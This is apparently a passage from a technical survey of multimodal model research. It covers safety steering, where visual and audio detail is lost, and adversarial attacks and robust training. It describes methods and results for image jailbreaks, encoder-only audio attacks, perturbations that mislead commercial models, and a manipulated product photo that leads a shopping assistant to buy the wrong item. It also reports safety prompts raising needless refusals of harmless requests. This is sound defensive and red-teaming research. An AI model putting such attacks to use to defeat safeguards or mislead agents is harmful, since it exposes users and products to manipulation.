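SafeSteer steers the model as it answers, without changing its parameters. A small classifier, trained on the model's activations, estimates how harmful the answer would become with each likely next token, and SafeSteer favours the safer tokens. If the input looks harmful, SafeSteer also shifts the activations by a vector computed from the difference between image-based and text-based harmful requests. The classifier takes about two minutes to train, and SafeSteer slowed answers by only 5%.

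On FigStep, the test in the table, SafeSteer nearly eliminated unsafe answers from the two Qwen models. LLaVA-1.5 still answered almost a quarter of the requests unsafely, perhaps because SafeSteer amplifies a model's existing ability to recognize harm, and a weaker model has less of that ability. Two of the three models lost some usefulness. Needless refusals fell, which is surprising for a safety method, but Zeng and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

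Xiao and colleagues' method, SRT, targets cross-modal safety drift. It computes a vector from the difference between harmful texts that the model refuses and harmful combinations that it answers, then trains the vector to have little effect on ordinary questions about pictures. On a test of harmful combinations, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the gain did not come from refusals alone. The researchers also report an unchanged score on MM-Vet, a general test, but they had trained the vector on its questions. The usefulness scores in the table come from a separate test.

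Steering is harder with speech. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard ways of computing a steering vector from recordings, and both made Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio more likely to comply with harmful requests. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations of harmful and harmless text overlapped in the early layers and separated later, while those of harmful and harmless speech were separate in every layer. The paper concludes that speech offers no reliable path from one group to the other.

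Written safety instructions could also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Lin and colleagues paired each harmful spoken request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a request to forge a bank statement with a request to obtain an official one. One instruction raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of the harmful requests from 62.0% to 90.0%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless ones from 21.6% to 63.6%. The average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered fell from 70.2% to 63.2%. On a general audio test without such pairs, needless refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so most of the problem would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark. The near-zero rates that Roh and colleagues achieved with a written instruction count only harmful requests, so they don't measure needless refusals.

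SARSteer instead computes its vector *v* from written refusals, then removes whatever *v* has in common with the main directions $u_i$ in which the activations for harmless requests vary:

$$v'=v-\sum_i (v\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Adding $v'$ pushes the model towards refusal without moving it along those directions, which should leave harmless requests mostly unaffected. Lin and colleagues report that this increased refusals of harmful speech while preserving ordinary answers. Like SRT and the method of D'Incà and colleagues, it relies on refusals the model learned from text, so the language model's existing safety training limits how well it can work.

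## Where detail is lost between the input and the answer (from 2024)

When a vision-language model gets a visible detail wrong, the fault can lie in the encoder, the connector or the language model. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair. An influential study from early 2024 traced such errors to the encoder, while most later studies have found more fault with the language model.

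### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of photographs that look clearly different but get almost the same embedding from CLIP. To find them automatically, they measured visual difference with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them *CLIP-blind pairs*.

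They then identified the difference in each pair and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart and gives the same answer for both gets no credit for that pair, so a model can score worse than guessing.

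Most of the models that Tong and colleagues tested scored below 25%, including LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4V and Gemini, the strongest at the time, scored above 25%, but GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. (If that figure is for single questions rather than pairs, people would get about 92% of the pairs right.) These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current products perform.

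Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types, such as direction, counting and viewpoint, and made a version of the test in which CLIP-type models had to match pictures with short descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP models got about 20% of the pairs right, and the best model got 39%. Larger models and more data helped with only two of the nine types, colour and the state an object is in. A model with 5 billion parameters scored 33%, less than a SigLIP model about a sixth of its size. Each type had only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score for that type by almost 7 percentage points.

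The types that were hard for CLIP were also hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with the encoder limiting these models, but some questions may be hard for any model. MMVP also draws its pairs from CLIP's worst cases, so it can't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. When Tong and colleagues blended DINOv2's vectors into CLIP's, LLaVA's MMVP score rose as DINOv2's share increased to 75%, but LLaVA became worse at following instructions. Giving LLaVA soft tokens from both encoders instead of blending the vectors improved the MMVP score without weakening instruction following.

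A CLIP-blind pair doesn't prove that the detail is missing from what the language model receives. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart, and later layers could magnify that difference. The similarity is also measured between pooled vectors, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which may differ much more.

### What a connector rearranges

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, examined the connector by checking whether it keeps similar images together. For an image *x*, they listed its *k* nearest neighbours in a collection, once with the encoder's vectors and once with the connector's output. The *neighbour overlap* is the share of images that appear on both lists:

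$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

An image's overlap is the share of its nearest neighbours that remain its nearest neighbours after the connector. LLaVA's average overlap was at most 61.6%, with lists of 100 neighbours. Idefics2, an open model whose connector compresses each image into 64 vectors, kept about half of the neighbours, and Qwen2.5-VL kept just over 10%.

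Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by using photographs from a collection covering 200 bird species to search for other pictures of the same species. The table shows how often the first five results included a picture of the right species.

| Model | Neighbours kept | Found before the connector | Found after the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.82% | 17.22% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.81% | 25.28% |
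| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.74% | 26.44% |

The connectors in LLaVA and Idefics2 each reduced the number of successful searches by about a fifth. (The paper's text gives a 41.4% fall for LLaVA, which doesn't match its table.) Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the neighbours most, yet searches succeeded more than twice as often afterwards. Since a connector can't add information, it must have made the distances depend more on differences between species and less on other differences. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL's encoder along with the rest of the model.

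A connector can change which embeddings are nearest neighbours without losing any information. Suppose three photographs have the embeddings A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), so that A's nearest neighbour is B. A connector that multiplies the first number by 10 moves B to (10, 0), and A's nearest neighbour becomes C. Dividing the first number by 10 would restore the original embeddings. Conversely, if the direction a dog faces changes only one very small number in the embedding, a connector could delete that number, and so lose the direction, while leaving nearly all neighbours in place.

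Li and colleagues therefore also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The average error on COCO was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. Images with larger errors tended to get worse captions from LLaVA and Idefics2, though the correlations were weak (-0.08 and -0.21). LLaVA misread a number in one photograph, and the patches showing the number were among the ten with the largest errors.

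The connector can't have caused all of these errors. Li and colleagues had standardised the vectors, so if the error is an average over the vectors' entries, a reconstruction network that always guessed the mean vector would score about 1. If so, the network for Qwen2.5-VL recovered essentially nothing, although Qwen2.5-VL can answer detailed questions about pictures. The error also depends on the type of network. Li and colleagues used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL but a simpler design for LLaVA, and when they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error was more than four times as large. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a loss in the connector from a failure of the reconstruction network.

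### Answers that the model contains but doesn't give

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at three points in the same models and compared them with the models' written answers. The table gives the percentage correct for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Guessing would score about 7% in the first three rows and 25% in the last two.

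| Task | Probe after encoder | Probe after connector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Accuracy on dogs and birds drops only a few points at the connector but more than 50 at the language model. The probes' training can't explain this difference on its own. Probes have an advantage over the model because they train on the task they are tested on, but the probe on the language model's output had the same advantage and still failed.

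Chandhok and colleagues attribute the failure to the data used to train LLaVA to interpret images. Only about 1,100 of its 665,000 second-stage training examples (0.17%) concern dog breeds. A larger language model helped only partly. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, named 49.4% of the breeds, while a probe on its encoder identified 91.0%.

The encoder's vectors contained the spatial arrangement, although Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder because its probe was right only half the time. In their tests, the larger LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, answered 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, while Vicuna, given the questions without pictures, got only 25.6%. LLaVA-1.5 must therefore have taken the arrangement from the encoder's vectors. The probe probably missed it because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the patch vectors first,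 which removes much of the information about where things are.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, ran most of their tests without training a probe. In one, the task is to match a marked point in a picture to one of four candidates in a second picture of the same scene, taken in different light or from another angle. The encoder's answer is the candidate whose patch vector is most similar to the marked point's. With DINOv2, this was right 81.9% of the time. A vision-language model built on the same encoder was right 17.0% of the time, and 25.1% when given a blank image instead. It also chose the letters A to D in nearly the same proportions with real pictures as with blank ones, so its answers seem to reflect the language model's bias toward certain letters.

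Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison after each layer. The visual information was still present after the connector and through most of the language model, and the few sharp drops came only at the last layer. They also trained a few extra vectors to place before the question, in case the model had misunderstood the wording, but accuracy rose only slightly.

In these models, the language model stayed frozen while the connector was trained, so it could not adapt to pictures. This may explain why the results were so close to guessing. But three widely used open models with more complete training also did worse than their encoders. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) had reported a similar mismatch in two other models. On two tasks easy enough for a five-year-old, probes on the encoders were right at least 99.47% of the time, while the full models did poorly.

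### Details without names

The studies above don't explain why a language model would ignore visual information. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model compares things by naming them. To match a bicycle's pedal in two photographs, a model can label both points "pedal" and match the words. The junction between the handlebars and the stem has no common name, so this strategy fails there.

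The tests used object parts, drawn shapes and faces, and the model was given four candidates each time. The probe in the table picks the candidate whose internal vectors are most similar to the reference's, using whichever layer works best. All figures are percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the model has to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
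| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Invented squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Famous faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The probe also does somewhat worse on things without names, but the accuracy of the model's answers drops more. Written reasoning makes the model almost as accurate as the probe when the parts have names, but it makes answers about squiggles much worse, because the model describes each shape inaccurately and then compares the descriptions.

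Shahgir and colleagues also tracked which vocabulary word each soft token was closest to at each layer. For a star, the closest word changed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star". Squiggles produced fewer distinct words. Teaching the model made-up names for the squiggles improved its matching considerably. Training it directly on the matching task worked even better, although the internal vectors then resembled distinct words less. The model can therefore learn to compare shapes without naming them, but its usual training doesn't teach it to.

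A model can recognise something in an image and still fail to use what it knows about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) reports that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they were built from. To say when a pictured tower was built, a model has to identify the tower and then recall the date. A written question gives the model the tower's name from the first layer, but if the model has to spend many layers identifying the tower from a picture, few are left for recalling the date.

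### Answers from memory

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that has learned about the illusion can correctly answer that the lines are equal without comparing them. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the pictures for 27 classic illusions so that the familiar answer became wrong, for instance by making one line visibly longer.

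Each question was asked in two opposite forms, such as whether the lines are the same and whether they are different, and a picture counted as correct only if both answers were right. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the changed ones. The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-5 kept giving the answers that fit the originals.

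Memory accounts for only part of this. Sun and colleagues made control pictures without the arrowheads or other features that create the illusion, and applied the same changes to them. GPT-5's score fell there too, from 96.55% to 52.24%. They divide the drop on illusions by the drop on controls:

$$R=\frac{91.72-4.45}{96.55-52.24}=\frac{87.27}{44.31}\approx 1.97$$

The change lowered GPT-5's scores about twice as much when the picture resembled a famous illusion. But the scores also fell without the illusion, so GPT-5 had trouble seeing the changes themselves too. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B the ratio was 0.13, which Sun and colleagues interpret as weak vision rather than strong memory. They had no access to GPT-5's internals, so they couldn't tell from its scores which part of the model missed the changes.

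### Events between frames

Video can lose information even before the encoder. If a system takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip, they are 3.75 seconds apart. An event that lasts *d* seconds and starts at a random moment in a clip of *T* seconds appears in at least one of *n* frames with probability

$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{dn}{T}\right)$$

A one-second event in this clip has a 16/60, or 27%, chance of being captured, so the system misses nearly three quarters of such events. Even one captured frame may not be enough, because it can't show which way something is moving, and a movement must last at least 7.5 seconds to be certain of appearing in two frames.

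A plausible guess by the language model can hide such a loss. If a cup is on the table in one frame and on the floor in the next, the model is likely to answer "it fell", even if someone put it there.

Using more frames reduces the problem but makes the input longer. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, gives results for the largest Qwen3-VL model with 64 frames and with 512. In a ten-minute video, those frames would be 9.4 and 1.2 seconds apart. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.2% in one test condition and from 33.3% to 36.8% in the other, a small gain for eight times as many frames. Either few of the questions depended on brief events, or the model couldn't make much use of the extra frames. Showing the model only the few frames that contain the answer would distinguish between these explanations.

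Frame counts also complicate comparisons between models. In the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro received one frame per second and GPT-5 received 50 frames per video. Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 to 12 points higher, but some of that lead may come from the difference in frame sampling.

### Tone of voice and contradictory sound

"That's just great" can be praise or a complaint, depending on the speaker's tone. A system that converts speech to text before giving it to a language model loses almost all of this difference. A system that passes on Whisper's vectors instead might keep it. But OpenAI trained Whisper to produce transcripts, and the transcript is the same in either tone, so the training doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping the tone, although some of it may survive.

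A probe could check this if the recordings contain the same sentences spoken in different tones. Otherwise, it could learn to recognise angry words instead of angry voices. If the probe can identify the tone from the encoder's vectors but the full model can't, the failure occurs after the encoder.

Sound can also contradict the picture, as when a video of a dog has a cat's meow on its soundtrack. If a model describes the sound as barking, it may have failed to recognise the meow, or it may have recognised it but followed the picture. Testing the model on the soundtrack alone shows which happened. In a system with separate encoders, the audio encoder produces the same vectors with or without the picture. So if the model identifies the cat from the sound alone but not with the video, the error arises where the language model combines the two inputs.

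Training on ordinary videos does little to prevent this error. Their sound and pictures usually agree, so a model can answer many questions about the sound from the picture. A fair test needs questions about both the picture and the sound, because a model that always answered from the soundtrack would pass a test about sound alone.

### Telling the causes apart

Comparing a probe at several points with the written answer is the most useful test for open models.

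| Result | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| No probe finds the detail in the encoder's patch vectors | Encoder |
| A probe finds it before the connector but not after | Connector |
| A probe finds it after the connector, but the answer is wrong | Language model |
| The model gives the same wrong answer with a blank image | Language model's habits |

The first two results are less conclusive than the others because a probe can fail even when the information is present. The probe may be too simple or, like the one for spatial arrangement, may work from averaged vectors. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the language model could easily have used it.

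Fu and colleagues tested this more directly by training the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters in each case. Training the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. In the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points, and how often the model chose each letter came much closer to how often that letter was correct. The exception was recognising three-dimensional objects from different angles, where the gains were smaller.

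The part that benefits most from training isn't necessarily the part at fault, because a language model can learn to compensate for a poor encoder or connector. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied this in three models with CLIP-based encoders by switching off some of the attention between vectors. They found that CLIP's vectors already contain information the language model can read directly, and that the language model can make up for weaknesses in them. The reverse also happens. Further training of the connector alone made Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system better at matching points between pictures.

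An intervention without training avoids this ambiguity. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the attention in a model's deep layers to find the parts of the image relevant to the question, then masked the image to highlight them. Accuracy improved in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. Since no parameters changed, the models must already have been able to locate and read the evidence, but had given it too little weight in their answers.

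## Shared encoders, transfer and robust training (from 2024)

Good encoders are expensive to train, so many products reuse a few public ones, such as CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Whisper. A weakness in one of these encoders could affect many products, including those whose language model is secret.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, point out that audio products often combine an open encoder such as Whisper with a private language model. They found that an attacker with access only to the audio encoder could make Qwen2-Audio produce whatever output the attacker chose.

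The evidence on whether image attacks transfer between models seems contradictory. A large 2024 study found that images made to get past one model's refusals almost never worked on another. But in 2026, images altered using public CLIP encoders changed how commercial models described them about half the time or more.

### Images that defeat refusals

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, computed jailbreak images with full access to one model and then tried them on others. Each image had to work with many harmful requests. The study covered more than 40 open models, which combined several image encoders and language models in different ways.

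Every image worked on the model it was made for, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. None of the images made for a single model worked on any other model, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. Attacking several models at once often improves transfer, so Schaeffer and colleagues also made images for groups of eight. Each took about as many steps to compute as an image for one model and worked on all eight, but failed on every model outside the group.

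The researchers then tested whether a jailbreak image transferred between closely related models, which started with the same CLIP encoder, language model and untrained connector. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were. With the image, the attacked model's rating was about 87.5%. In related models trained on additional data, the image raised the rating from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The image also lost most of its effect on later versions of the attacked model. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the rating was about 40% with the image and 30% without it.

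The jailbreak image didn't transfer at all between one pair of related models, even though they shared an image encoder. The attacked model's connector and language model had been trained together from the start, while the other model's connector had first been trained alone, as in LLaVA. Neither procedure changes the encoder, so both models received the same vectors from it. The jailbreak must have depended on what the connector and language model did with those vectors.

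Images made to attack eight models closely related to a target worked almost as well on the target as on those eight, except when the target was the model whose connector had been trained separately. An attacker is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a secret commercial model, but a company that adapts an open model may be more exposed, because anyone can download the original and train variants of it.

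Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed to transfer because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512-pixel square image has 512 × 512 × 3 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images is

$$256^{512\times512\times3}\approx10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

An earlier attack that added 20 tokens to a written request had only about $10^{100}$ options, and its results transferred to commercial models. There are far more possible images, so the search can probably find one that exploits peculiarities of any eight models, which would explain why eight were no harder to attack than one. This is a conjecture, and the researchers say they don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods.

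### Images that change a description

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph so that a model would describe it as if it were an unrelated target picture. They used three public CLIP encoders, had no access to the attacked models, and changed no colour value by more than 16/255.

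They tested 15 models on 1,000 pairs, each made up of a photograph and a target picture. Each model described both the altered photograph and the target, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for some of the models, and for three of them it also gives the rate when the attacker used only one CLIP encoder.

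| Model | Three CLIP encoders | One CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | – |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.1% | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 57.3% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.0% | – |

A success doesn't always mean that the model described only the target picture. For GPT-5.4, the average similarity over all pairs was only 0.41. Letting the three commercial models reason before answering changed the attack's success rates by less than three percentage points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack takes effect before the reasoning starts, so the model reasons from misleading evidence.

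Success also depended heavily on the attack method. Four older attacks, run on 100 of the pairs with the same bound, succeeded at most 1% of the time on the six commercial models tested without extra reasoning. Results from those attacks alone could have made the models seem immune. A better method might likewise produce jailbreak images that transfer where the 2024 ones did not.

Similarity between encoders seems to explain only part of how well a perturbation made on CLIP transfers to other models. In a preliminary 2026 probe of encoder families, success rates were 82% on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP (a later variant of CLIP), 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, the encoder in the InternVL models. This suggests that perturbations transfer better to similar encoders, but the families also differ in size and training data, and the results from Yuan and colleagues don't follow the pattern closely.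 Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 both have encoders derived from SigLIP, yet the attack succeeded about 81% of the time on the smaller Qwen3-VL and 28% on Gemma 3. The rest of the model, or the further training of the encoder, must also matter.

### Whether the different aims explain the results

The description attack makes one picture's vectors resemble those of another real picture. Encoders trained on similar web data learn to represent many of the same things, so a change that makes three encoders represent a picture as a tiger has a fair chance of working on a fourth. The connector and the language model then only have to work normally, because developers have trained them to describe whatever the encoder's vectors represent.

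A jailbreak image can work without resembling anything, as long as its soft tokens make the language model less likely to refuse. Those tokens may have that effect only in the model under attack. A different connector turns the same encoder output into different soft tokens. This would explain why the jailbreak image failed on the related model whose connector had been trained separately.

How freely the search could change the image could also have affected transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues let each colour value take any of its 256 levels, and their images didn't transfer. Yuan and colleagues allowed changes of at most 16 levels and required the result to match a real picture in three encoders at once, and their images did transfer. This fits the conjecture that tighter constraints help transfer, but the two studies also used different methods and models. Their aims differed too, since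 a jailbreak image had to work with many requests, while an altered photograph had to match only one target. To isolate the effect of the aim, researchers would have to pursue both aims with the same method on the same models.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studies an attack in which a merchant alters a product photograph so that a shopping assistant buys an expensive item when the user asked for the cheapest. Photographs altered using two open vision-language models, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, led GPT-4o to pick the expensive item in 41% of 200 scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%. Without the attack, the rate was 2%. When the attacker used only one open model, the attack succeeded 9% to 13% of the time.

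Like the jailbreaks, these images were optimised for a complete model's output, yet they transferred. So optimising an image through the language model doesn't by itself prevent transfer. But Qian and Kang also moved the image's embedding towards those of cheap products, which may explain most of the transfer to the commercial models. Their evidence is also weak because each scenario had only two items and one decision, the attacker knew the screen layout, and the commercial models were already old by 2026.

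The difference in aims is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the conflict, though nobody has isolated its effect. A model given an altered image may keep refusing harmful requests and still describe the image wrongly. Wrong descriptions can do damage without any jailbreak, for example if a website relies on them to find forbidden pictures.

### Keeping a perturbed image near its original embedding

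The usual way to make a network resist perturbations is *adversarial training*. At each step, the training program computes the perturbation that most worsens the current network's output, then adjusts the network to give the right output anyway. An early version for CLIP, called TeCoA, used ImageNet's class names to define the right output. It made CLIP more robust, but the resulting encoder worked poorly on images unlike ImageNet's and made vision-language models that used it worse.

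*Robust CLIP*, published by Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, replaced the class names with CLIP's own embeddings. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, give its objective as

$$\min_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)-g_{\omega}(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $g_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the frozen original image encoder, and $g_\omega$ is a copy with trainable parameters ω. For each image $x_i$, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$, within the bound ε, that moves the copy's embedding farthest from the frozen encoder's embedding of the clean image. The outer minimisation adjusts ω to reduce that distance.

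Suppose the original encoder gives a clean photograph the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the worst perturbation moves the copy's embedding to (-0.8, 0.6), at right angles to it. The squared distance between the two embeddings is 1.96 + 0.04 = 2, and their cosine similarity is 0. If training brings the perturbed embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance falls to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the cosine similarity rises to 0.96.

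The method needs neither labels nor captions. Because the new encoder's embeddings stay close to CLIP's, a developer can also put it into an existing LLaVA without retraining the connector or the language model. At a bound of 2/255, an attacker with full access reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 0%. The robust version scored 74.7% on clean images and 47.6% on perturbed ones. (Robust accuracy always refers to the strongest attack that the researchers tried, so a better attack could lower it.)

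Zhang and colleagues had expected in 2023 that training on perturbed examples would greatly reduce accuracy on unperturbed ones. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on ImageNet, but by more on other kinds of images.

### Adversarial training from the beginning

Robust CLIP takes a finished encoder and trains it further on ImageNet pictures. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP-type model, ΔCLIP, on perturbed pictures from the start, using about a billion image-text pairs from the web. ΔCLIP minimises the usual contrastive loss on pictures perturbed to match the wrong captions. They first trained the text encoder on unaltered data, then froze it.

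Adversarial training requires computing new perturbations for every batch. Wang and colleagues estimate that this often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. They reduced the computation by using small images for most of the training and larger ones at the end. The whole run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's chips.

At a bound of 4/255, ΔCLIP scored 60.0% on ImageNet, compared with 35.4% for the version of Robust CLIP trained at that bound. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 74.8% compared with 70.8%. Part of this advantage may come from ΔCLIP's larger size, larger input images and different training data, which included captions written by a model, rather than from adversarial pretraining.

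The "double" in the title refers to a second round of adversarial training, this time on LLaVA as a whole, with perturbations meant to make the language model predict the wrong next word. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2's questions about photographs, first with clean images and then under attack at two limits on perturbation size.

| LLaVA's image encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
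| Ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with LLaVA also trained on perturbed images | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The second round helped little at 4/255 but added 11 points at 8/255, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 5 points. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model became useless. This may be because perturbations can move ordinary CLIP's vectors almost anywhere. The language model is then trained to give the right answer from vectors that seem to describe something else, and may learn to ignore the picture.

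### Robust text encoders

An attacker can also alter text, such as a search phrase. To defend against this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LEAF, which applies Robust CLIP's objective to the text encoder. Training keeps the embedding of an altered sentence close to CLIP's embedding of the original, with a limit on how many characters the attacker may replace, insert or delete.

Changing one character can turn a word into another with a different meaning, such as "cat" into "car", and the encoder should not treat the two alike. During training, LEAF therefore excludes changes that create new English words. With a robust text encoder trained without this rule, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for Robust CLIP with its original text encoder. With the rule, accuracy fell by about two points.

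In a test of sorting news articles by topic, changing one character reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 44.5% when only the image encoder was robust. When LEAF's robust text encoder was added, accuracy was 78.0% on the original articles and 63.2% under attack. Training on random character changes alone gave about half of the improvement.

The robust encoders also made image search less sensitive to altered captions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed two characters in each of 1,000 COCO captions to make them resemble an unrelated phrase, then searched for pictures with the altered captions. The share of searches that returned the right picture first fell from 49.1% to 30.7% with ordinary CLIP, and from 48.7% to 40.2% with the robust encoders.

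Robust text embeddings also reveal more about the original text. The researchers tried to reconstruct captions from their embeddings and recovered 34% of the words with ordinary CLIP and 46% with LEAF, though mostly in the wrong order. They think this makes the encoder easier to interpret, but it could also be a privacy risk for a company that stores embeddings of private text.

LEAF's image and text encoders were trained separately, and nobody tested them against an attacker who alters a picture and its text together. The study also left out attacks that replace whole words, because these often change the meaning.

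### Whether to stay close to CLIP

Robust CLIP can replace the original encoder only because it imitates CLIP's embeddings. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that this imitation limits how robust an encoder can become. Suppose CLIP distinguishes two kinds of fabric by a texture so faint that a perturbation within the bound can erase it. An encoder that resists this perturbation can't rely on the texture, so it can't reproduce CLIP's embeddings for both fabrics.

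Malik and colleagues therefore trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial pretraining. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about pictures averaged 11.7 points higher than with encoders that imitate CLIP. Captions improved by 28 points on CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. An ordinary LLaVA scores about 122 on CIDEr for clean COCO pictures. Adversarial training of LLaVA itself added another 4.3 points for questions and 1.9 for captions. The same training made a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP worse on both clean and perturbed images, as in the earlier study.

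They also found a way to predict, with little computation, which encoders would work well. They trained a single matrix to convert a robust encoder's output into CLIP's embeddings, then tested zero-shot classification under attack. Encoders pretrained on perturbed web images with captions did well, but those trained only to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures did not. Robustness learned from a fixed set of labels therefore seems to carry over poorly to language.

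Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, instead keep Robust CLIP's objective. Their method, DAFT, adds a second term that moves a perturbed picture's embedding towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They report higher robust accuracy than earlier fine-tuning methods on classification, captioning and questions about pictures at a perturbation bound of 2/255. A DAFT encoder can replace CLIP's without changes to the rest of the model, whereas the approach of Malik and colleagues requires retraining LLaVA.

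Malik and colleagues also tried randomly transforming each picture before an ordinary encoder processed it. This raised performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, without retraining. But the attacker in this test, despite having full access to the model, didn't know about the transformations. Compression had looked just as promising against adversarial illusions until attackers took it into account.

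### The costs of robust training

Accuracy on ImageNet does not show all the damage that robust training does. The next table, based on results from *Double Visual Defense*, includes several datasets that show the same kinds of objects under other conditions. All rows except the second are for clean images. The two versions of Robust CLIP differ in the bound used during training.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP, 2/255 | Robust CLIP, 4/255 | ΔCLIP |
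|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.5% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, perturbed at 4/255 | 0% | 17.4% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
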